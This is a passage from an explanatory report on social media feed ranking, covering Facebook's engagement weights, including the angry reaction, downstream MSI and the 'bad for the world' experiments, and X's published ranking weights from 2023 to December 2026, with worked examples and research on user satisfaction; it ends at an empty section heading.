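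Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook also often set very high weights for new features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could reach 600 times the usual level. Employees later blamed this for the extremely fast spread of several poor videos. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

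### Effects on Facebook's own metrics

Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But a 2019 research note that Metz quotes lists time spent looking at News Feed among the metrics that rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, such as its video pages.

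Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

MSI was a proxy for the outcomes Facebook wanted, and the company gave up some of it when it conflicted with daily use. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and the ranking team saw that it could make up the loss by showing more recommended video. By the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the team concluded that raising MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people open the app.

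### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

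Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern that November. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. This is a correlation, and a contentious subject might attract both clicks and angry comments without one causing the other. Either way, a publisher looking at its own statistics would see that contentious subjects got more clicks.

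Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers reported in April 2019 that these parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

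This evidence comes from parties describing their own conduct, and it suited them to blame an algorithm for negative campaigning. Politics in these countries was also changing for other reasons. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, a period that began before the new ranking. Still, parties in several countries independently described the same incentive, the one the weights would be expected to create.

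An ordinary A/B test would have missed most of this, because comparing users on two versions of the ranking can't reveal an effect that both groups share. Facebook says it tested three strengths of the MSI scale on a subset of users before launch. While most users still had the old feed, publishers had little reason to change what they wrote. Once the new weights applied to everyone, publishers changed their posts, and those posts reached users in every group.

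Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied to Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change isn't the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team works to limit the damage. Neither reply contradicts what the publishers and parties said about their own posts.

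### The angry reaction goes from five points to zero

Facebook added the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in 2016. From 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each reaction as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger emotional response. Facebook said publicly that it weighted reactions only a little more than likes. An employee warned at the time that the extra weight could favour controversial posts and lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait.

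The fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for emphasising anger in its opening. The volumes support that criticism. Facebook counted 429 million angry reactions a week in 2020, compared with 11 billion loves and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points and the loves 55 billion. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found angry reactions "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

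Consider a family photo with a 15% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a love, and a political post with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reaction. Each also has a 0.5% chance of a significant comment, worth 30 points. With these invented predictions, Facebook's successive weights give the following scores:

| Period | Weight of angry | Weight of love | Family photo | Political post |
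|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The political post still ranks first after the 2018 cut to 4. The order changes only when the common weight drops below about 3.3, and Facebook didn't set it that low until 2020.

Staff had proposed larger cuts long before then. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, though Merrill and Oremus found no record of its effects. Demotion typically halved a post's score. The average score was a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. A few posts reached a billion, so they could still appear at the top of the feed after being demoted.

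From July 2019 employees circulated plans to give the angry, "wow" and "haha" reactions the same weight as a like or no weight, while leaving "love" and "sad" at four. Facebook dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because it was wary of treating some emotions as better than others. During 2020 it cut the weight of all the reactions to 1.5, after research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their posts.

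The final choice for anger's weight was between zero and half a point. According to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes, employees asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable" and settled on zero. So the weight depended partly on how the company expected to explain it in public.

Merrill and Oremus give no measured effects for the cuts to 4 and 1.5. After the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The published accounts don't give the size of these reductions. This cut was also part of a wider revision that stopped counting single-character comments. A comment containing only a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. No longer counting them may have contributed to the improvement.

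### Credit for engagement further down the chain

The MSI formula had another term, called "downstream MSI", which looked beyond the person whose feed the system was ranking. It raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next. In simplified form,

score = the viewer's own predicted interactions + predicted interactions further down the chain

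Suppose a friend's photo scores 0.40 on the viewer's own interactions and a rumour scores 0.25. If the model predicts that nobody will reshare the photo but that the rumour will add 0.30 from interactions among later viewers, the rumour ranks higher, at 0.55 to 0.40. The viewer is shown the less appealing post because of how other people are predicted to respond to it.

Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team responsible for content quality later focused on the downstream term. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't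 report the size of the effect.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team's work on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". That condition made approval unlikely, because the downstream term existed to increase comments and reshares. Removing it would tend to lower MSI even if every lost interaction was an argument about a false story.

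Restricting the change to civic and health posts also meant relying on classifiers to find them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked internal note, explains that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. Employees planned a month-long test on 4% of users, a quarter of them in a control group. The test would compare removing the downstream term for all content, slowing fast-moving reshares, and demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. The team thought these methods would be easier to defend because they don't depend on judging what a post says. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as MSI and sessions.

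In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom explained that, for sensitive subjects, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked more than five million posts by 40 news organisations and found that reactions to them fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024. Reactions to 21 non-news pages rose over the same period, so a general decline in Facebook use probably does not explain the drop. Low-quality news sources lost the most. Reactions to news rose again after Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed its policy in 2025.

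### The "bad for the world" test

The clearest example of a metric blocking a change comes from November 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that employees called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, and used it to demote them.

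The first version demoted them strongly. People saw less objectionable content, but they opened Facebook less often. The team described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" and tried again. The second version demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

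In effect, the team was looking for

the largest reduction in "bad for the world" posts, subject to no fall in sessions

Sessions worked as a guardrail metric with the limit set at zero, which ruled out any version of the feed that lowered them, however much it reduced harmful posts. In a weighted sum of the two outcomes, a large enough reduction in harmful posts could have made up for a small loss of sessions, but with the guardrail nobody had to decide openly how many sessions a less harmful feed was worth.

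Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the reporters had no power to make such decisions. Facebook's leaders could also put other goals first. After the 2020 election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for news publishers' quality, which made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for cleaning up the platform, said it had always been temporary.

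A fall in sessions can also be evidence that users have lost something they value. When platforms ask people about sensitive material, such as bad language or fiercely partisan politics, they often respond fairly positively. Demoting clickbait tends to bring people back more often, whereas demoting sensitive posts often drives some of them away. This may be why Facebook could stop counting angry reactions without losing activity but could not strongly demote posts that people considered bad for the world.

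However, the survey was about the world, while sessions measure only whether a user returns. A false story about a vaccine can keep readers coming back to Facebook while harming people who never use it. Neither session counts nor a survey about what users enjoy would detect that harm.

### Ranking trained on surveys

Facebook has used surveys for years to correct for misleading engagement signals. A July 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explained that Facebook was combining survey answers with actions such as hiding or reporting posts to predict what people would not want to see. When Meta introduced buttons for seeing more or less of something in 2022, it noted that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see fewer similar ones.

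Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Engineers convert the ratings to yes or no and train a small model to predict them. This model uses the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour as inputs, so it can learn from relatively few answers, much like YouTube's model for predicting satisfaction.

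The model outputs the probability that a viewer will find the video a good match, which becomes another term in the final value formula. A high probability modestly boosts the video, and a low one demotes it. When Facebook's older rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the viewer agreed 48.3% of the time. The new model raised that to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a good match, up from 45.4%.

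In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are the least surprising result, since engineers trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. Meta also reports higher retention, which would be stronger evidence, but gives no figure. Violations of its content rules fell by only 0.34%.

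Other Meta researchers have looked for a survey question that predicts retention better. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions on a large social platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions were whether a video matched the viewer's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question predicted next-day return better than answers to the other two or engagement signals did. In a 14-day A/B test, a model based on those answers improved engagement, retention and measures of content quality.

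This makes the survey a closer proxy for the company's own goal, and it gives people who rarely like or comment more influence over their feeds. But it leaves out what the 2020 survey tried to measure. Someone who thinks a video is bad for the world but expects to come back for more like it would rate it highly.

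## X: the published weights

Facebook's weights became public through leaked documents, but X published its own in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and again in August 2026. Outsiders can therefore read X's value model and follow many of the changes to it.

### The 2023 formula

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter released much of the code behind "For You", the default feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. The code didn't contain the weights. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in a README, the explanatory file that comes with a software project. Arvind Narayanan wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this was the first time a major platform had published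 its engagement formula. Twitter stored the weights separately because it adjusted them often, and it had already updated the file once by the time Narayanan wrote.

These are the weights from the April 2023 README, which the marketing site PostEverywhere reproduces:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 |
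| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less, or block or mute the author | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

The team had started from a simple rule. As *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the released code, explains, it gave common actions low weights and rare ones high weights, so that each would contribute a similar amount to an average post's score. For the positive actions, that means

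w_k ≈ c / (average p_k)

with the same constant c for every action. If users like one post in 50 and reply to one in 1,000, a reply gets 20 times the weight of a like. The team later adjusted the weights from time to time to improve the platform's metrics, which it could do without deploying new code.

The starting rule was itself a choice to give replies as a whole as much influence on the feed as likes as a whole. After the adjustments, each weight reflected both how rare the action was and which changes had raised the metrics. An outsider can't tell how much of the reply weight of 13.5 came from each.

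Outsiders also couldn't calculate the score of a real post, because they had the weights but not the probabilities the weights multiply. Narayanan pointed out that Twitter couldn't release its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy.

### A new model, the same kind of sum

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the feed's new code within a week and again every four weeks. X released it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The README for that release, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, describes the ranker as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted the ranker from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI.

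The 2023 ranker took in several thousand features describing the user, the author, the post and past engagement (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*). Engineers had to invent these features by hand, such as a count of how often a user had replied to a particular author in the past month. The transformer instead takes in a user's recent likes, replies and other actions and learns which patterns help predict the next one. X wrote in its README that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" (quoted in helloai, *X just open sourced its algorithm*).

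Removing hand-built features changes how the system predicts that someone will reply, but the weights are still, as Li and Gao put it, a judgement made by the platform. A perfect model might predict that a user has a 3% chance of liking one post and a 0.4% chance of replying to another, but no one can work out from the user's history how many likes a reply is worth. X still had to choose which actions to predict, how much weight to give each and which rules to apply afterwards.

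The January code combined the predictions in a weighted sum, as the 2023 system had. However, X kept the weights secret, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. People still chose these weights, although X had advertised the release as the end of manual features.

A second release, on 15 May, added systems for placing advertisements and finding candidate posts. Its README, *X algorithm*, also lists new information about users who follow each other. The ranker now combined 19 predictions, but the public code still came with demonstration weights. Zhu, in *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, used this code to score 537,000 sports posts and compared the order with a real For You feed. The rank correlation was −0.10, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The result shows that the code revealed little about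 the feed at that stage, although this was one user's test on one subject and the demonstration weights were not the only difference from the live system.

### The weights of August 2026

X published the working weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Keith Coleman, a vice president of product, said the company wanted people to audit and criticise the code, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. The release also included code for training the ranker, now called Phoenix, and synthetic data for trying it out.

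*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) copies the main values from the repository, and they match those in Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share in another way | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
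| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Each second spent viewing the post | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X explains in a comment above the weights that they reflect both how much it values an action and how often the action happens. People rarely copy links, so the prediction that someone will copy one would hardly affect the ranking without a large weight. The weight of 20 for copying a link therefore doesn't mean that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

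The weight on viewing time is small, but the model multiplies it by a number of seconds, which can be much larger than any probability. If the model's output is in plain seconds, five seconds of predicted viewing add 0.02 to a post's score, as much as a 4% chance of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, warns that normalisation inside the model may change such comparisons. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of any reward for pausing over a post while scrolling, arguing that such a reward amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at.

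### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct people who claimed, soon after the August release, that one report wipes out 468 likes. They had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5.

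Suppose the model gives one viewer a 3% chance of liking a post, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.002% chance of reporting it. A second viewer has the same chances of liking and replying, but is ten times as likely to report the post. Leaving out the other actions, the scores are:

| | Like | Reply | Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First viewer, P(report) = 0.00002 | +0.0150 | +0.0200 | −0.0047 | 0.030 |
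| Second viewer, P(report) = 0.0002 | +0.0150 | +0.0200 | −0.0468 | −0.012 |

The post could do well in the first viewer's feed and badly in the second's, even if nobody has ever reported it. The total reaches zero when the chance of a report is about 1 in 6,700. A separate rule compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero and keeps them in order. For the second viewer, the post would rank below every post whose total was zero or more.

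X says the probability of a report is on average more than 1,000 times lower than that of a like. The report weight is 468 times the size of the like weight, so the average report term subtracts less than half as much as the average like term adds. If the report weight were −5 instead of −234, the second viewer's higher chance of reporting would lower the post's score by only 0.001, leaving it almost unchanged.

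Large weights also magnify errors in predicting the rarest actions. If the model overestimates the chance of a report by 0.01 percentage points, the score falls by 0.023, as much as it would if the predicted chance of a like fell by almost five percentage points. The model also has far fewer reports than likes to learn from, so the predictions that most need good calibration are especially hard to calibrate.

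According to X's comments in the code, a report mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who made it. The formula doesn't subtract a fixed penalty for each report, which makes it harder for an organised group to bury a post. A report also counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, so reports from people who followed a link from a group chat shouldn't have the same effect. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

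### Adjustments after the sum

Twitter adjusted the weighted sum to get a post's final score. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this doesn't necessarily mean two to four times the audience, because the effect on reach depends on which other posts compete for each user's feed and how people respond.

The August 2026 code also contains several adjustments. One prevents a prolific author from filling the feed. When several posts by the same person compete in one batch, the system multiplies the score of the nth by

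0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(n−1)

An author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The multiplier never falls below 25%. The penalty applies within a batch, so an author who posts in the morning and again in the evening may avoid it.

Another multiplier, 0.75, applies to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. If the post that scored 0.030 above were the third in the batch from the same unfollowed account, its score would fall to 0.030 × 0.4375 × 0.75, or about 0.010.

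New authors get help in a different way. The system can lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about 15th or 16th place in the feed, if the post is less than a day old and has had fewer than 1,000 views. This gives X evidence that ordinary ranking might never produce, because a post that nobody sees gets no likes or replies and leaves the model little to learn from.

Finally, a variety step penalises posts that closely resemble others in the feed. A setting of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1, controls how strongly the system favours high scores over variety. People chose these rules and the numbers in them, even though X had claimed in its README to have removed "most heuristics" (rules of thumb).

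The published numbers don't apply to every user at every moment. According to Antipov, some of the settings for new authors vary by experimental group, so two people may get feeds ranked under different rules on the same day. The code can also withhold a fixed percentage of pairings between posts and viewers for experiments, whereas the holdout groups described earlier set aside whole users. X had set this percentage to zero by default but could change it while the system was running.

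This flexibility is useful for A/B tests, but it makes the code harder to verify. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* doubted that the live system matched the release, and one suspected that X would publish accurate general code but not the settings it changes in operation. In July, Musk had promised to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

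### From 2023 to August 2026

The largest change among the positive weights was to replies. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like in 2023 and 10 times as much in August 2026. The published list no longer includes the 75 points for a reply that the author engages with. In the worked example, replies make up 57% of the positive total under the August weights and would have made up 78% under the 2023 weights.

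X also split the old weight of −74 for negative feedback into separate weights for "not interested", mute and block. It cut the penalty for a report by more than a third and left the like weight at 0.5. The old and new weights are only partly comparable, because X replaced the ranking model in the meantime and a weight's effect depends on the predictions it multiplies.

X hasn't published a reason for each weight. A study found that replying to infuriating posts brought users more of them. In response, Nikita Bier of X confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said, "This is no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. The lower reply weight supports the claim that X favours replies less than before, but X still gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, partly because replies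 are rarer.

X gave a fuller explanation for one change, which raised the value of replies between people who follow each other. Bier wrote in July 2026 that the algorithm had been missing data on these mutual follows, so friends appeared less often in people's replies. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him as saying the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize".

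In the August code, the boost adds 15 to the reply weight, raising it from 5 to 20, when an original post comes from someone the viewer follows who also follows the viewer. With a reply chance of 0.4%, the reply term rises from 0.02 to 0.08. If the viewer is very unlikely to reply, the boost makes almost no difference. Facebook's affinity score multiplied the whole sum, so it could lift a close friend's post even if the viewer would only like it, not reply.

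### Changes since August

X has kept adjusting the weights. Mick tracks the public releases in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. The first two steps were exactly 10% each and the last was 5%. The round percentages suggest that people chose these changes, though X hasn't explained how.

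Mick summarises the latest step as "not interested" costing more. That is true of the number itself, but X has also raised the like weight, from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, "not interested" and the other negative actions now count for less than they did in August:

| Weight relative to a like | 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied link | – | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | 148 (combined) | 86 | 79 |
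| Mute | 148 (combined) | 118 | 83 |
| Report | 738 | 468 | 331 |

The weights for mute, block and report haven't changed since August. A post that people like but some would rather not see may therefore rank higher now than it would have then. A post whose score comes mainly from copied links would rank lower, because X has kept that weight at 20 but increased the penalty for "not interested".

X also changed how it weights clicks. According to Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, the weight on a click had fallen from 0.4 in August to 0.274 by November, but a click followed by at least ten seconds of reading received another 0.385, for a total of 0.659. YouTube made a similar correction in 2012, when it began to favour watch time over clicks.

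Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two new models in October, one to predict viewing time more accurately and one to find posts that people will read to the end. More accurate predictions of viewing time can reorder the feed even if the weight on viewing time stays the same. Musk also said that "user active seconds" were reaching new highs almost every day. If X judges new versions by that figure, it will be rewarding viewing time in both loops, as YouTube once did. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have compared with the existing signals.

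The help for new authors has changed too. By December it covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers, but only for a post's first two hours or 200 views.

Another recent change targets posts that push people to reply, share or click. An automated check based on Grok labels posts that appear to do this. According to X, a post labelled as reply bait gets no points for predicted replies, and the same principle applies to shares and clicks. Without such a rule, accurate predictions would raise these posts' scores, as they do for clickbait headlines.

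X added the labels on 19 November with the feature switched off. In early December it began checking them for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed. Mick thinks the penalty is probably active, but the final switch is missing from the public code.

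## X: what the weighted feed delivers

X's published weights show which reactions its ranking rewards, but not whether people value the posts it ranks highest. Outside researchers can't run X's A/B tests, so they have collected users' feeds through browser extensions, asked the users about the posts, and rebuilt part of the ranker in a simulation.

### Tweets people engage with and tweets they want

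*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter released its code. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

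These are the average differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary:

| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Author is hostile to the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
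| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to the newest tweets from accounts they followed, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make users happier and less angry, because Twitter used A/B tests to find versions that kept people coming back. Users did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

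The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not and 0 if the user was indifferent, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

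Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first version broke ties at random. A second version ranked tied tweets lower if they were hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

The test used about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include more civil posts from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

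### Declared values and amplified values

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their principles instead of individual tweets. In September and October 2024, 715 American users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds.

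A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. Labelling takes some interpretation. For example, *Whose Values?* (2025), which describes the method, lists a post telling antisemites they don't belong in the pro-Palestinian movement under both caring and tradition. Because people disagree about such labels, the model accounts for differences between raters.

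To measure amplification, the researchers took the posts in the "Following" feed as the pool from which X could choose. They then estimated how the values in a post related to its promotion into "For You". In simplified form,

promotion = Σ β_v · (strength of value v in the post) + an adjustment for the user

A positive β_v means X tended to promote posts expressing value v. The actual calculation first combined the 19 values into four measures, because many values occur together.

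Finally, the researchers compared the order of these coefficients with the order in which each person ranked the values. The table does this for five of the published coefficients and one invented user:

| Value | β_v | Order of amplification | User's own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following rules | +0.023 | 1 | 5 |
| Tradition | +0.017 | 2 | 3 |
| Preserving nature | −0.003 | 3 | 4 |
| Concern for all people | −0.006 | 4 | 2 |
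| Caring | −0.012 | 5 | 1 |

If d is the difference between the two positions of a value and n is the number of values, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 38) / 120 = −0.9

A correlation of −1 would mean that one order was the exact reverse of the other. Across all 19 values, the average for real users was −0.15, a much weaker mismatch than in this example. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values better, with an average correlation of +0.30. People had chosen accounts that broadly reflected what they cared about, but X's selection from those accounts slightly favored the values they ranked lower.

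The coefficients appear to describe X's ranking across the whole sample rather than for each user. If so, the result means X favoured posts about order, security and tradition over posts about care for others, while its users on average had the opposite priorities. It wouldn't mean that X learns each user's values and works against them.

The evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans. In the first study, the mismatch was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In the second, it was −0.20 for Democrats, while Republicans had a slight positive match of +0.04.

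Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The link between values and engagement was weaker for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats (−0.07), perhaps because they were arguing. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded actions, but the 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. A user who argues with infuriating posts could therefore lead the model to predict more replies to such posts, and the formula would rank those posts higher.

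This explanation fits the numbers, but the study didn't test it directly. The behavioural data cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the finding depends on about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts showed the opposite.

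Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the explanation some support in a response quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger, and that the reply boost for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an "order of magnitude". He didn't explain how X had measured the reduction. The boost can push strangers' posts down by lifting friends' posts above them, though it doesn't lower the reply weight on strangers' posts.

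### When quick reactions replace thoughtful ones

Li and Gao argue that the bigger problem is the weighted sum itself. They divide engagement into quick reactions, such as likes and reposts, and more thoughtful responses, such as replies and quotes, which require writing something. In a weighted sum, enough predicted quick reactions can always make up for missing thoughtful responses, a flaw they call "engagement fungibility."

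Under the 2023 weights, a 27-percentage-point increase in a post's like probability made up for a one-point decrease in its reply probability. This exchange rate was the same whether the post was likely to get many replies or almost none. Li and Gao prove that any formula with fixed exchange rates between quick and thoughtful actions ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights changes the rates but doesn't stop one kind of engagement from making up for the other.

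This matters for misinformation if unreliable sources attract a different mix of engagement. Li and Gao studied posts from the 2024 US election campaign and judged each post's credibility by the website it linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of replies, reposts and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news.

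Their proposed remedy is a gate that reduces a post's score when the model predicts few replies and quotes:

gated score = S · σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

Here S is the ordinary weighted sum, S_slow is the part that comes from replies and quotes, and θ is the threshold. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the scale sets how steeply. The following invented example uses the 2023 weights, a threshold of 0.4, a scale of 0.1 and no quotes:

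| | P(reply) | P(repost) | P(like) | S_slow | S | Gate | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

The weighted sum puts A first because its likes and reposts make up for its lack of replies, while the gate puts B well ahead. A higher reply weight would also put B first, but it would apply the same new exchange rate between replies and other actions to every post. With the gate, an increase in the predicted chance of a like adds only 21% of its usual value to A's score, compared with 80% for B's. The exchange rate also varies in YouTube's weighted multiplication, because a near-zero prediction with a positive exponent pulls down the whole score.

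### What the simulation found

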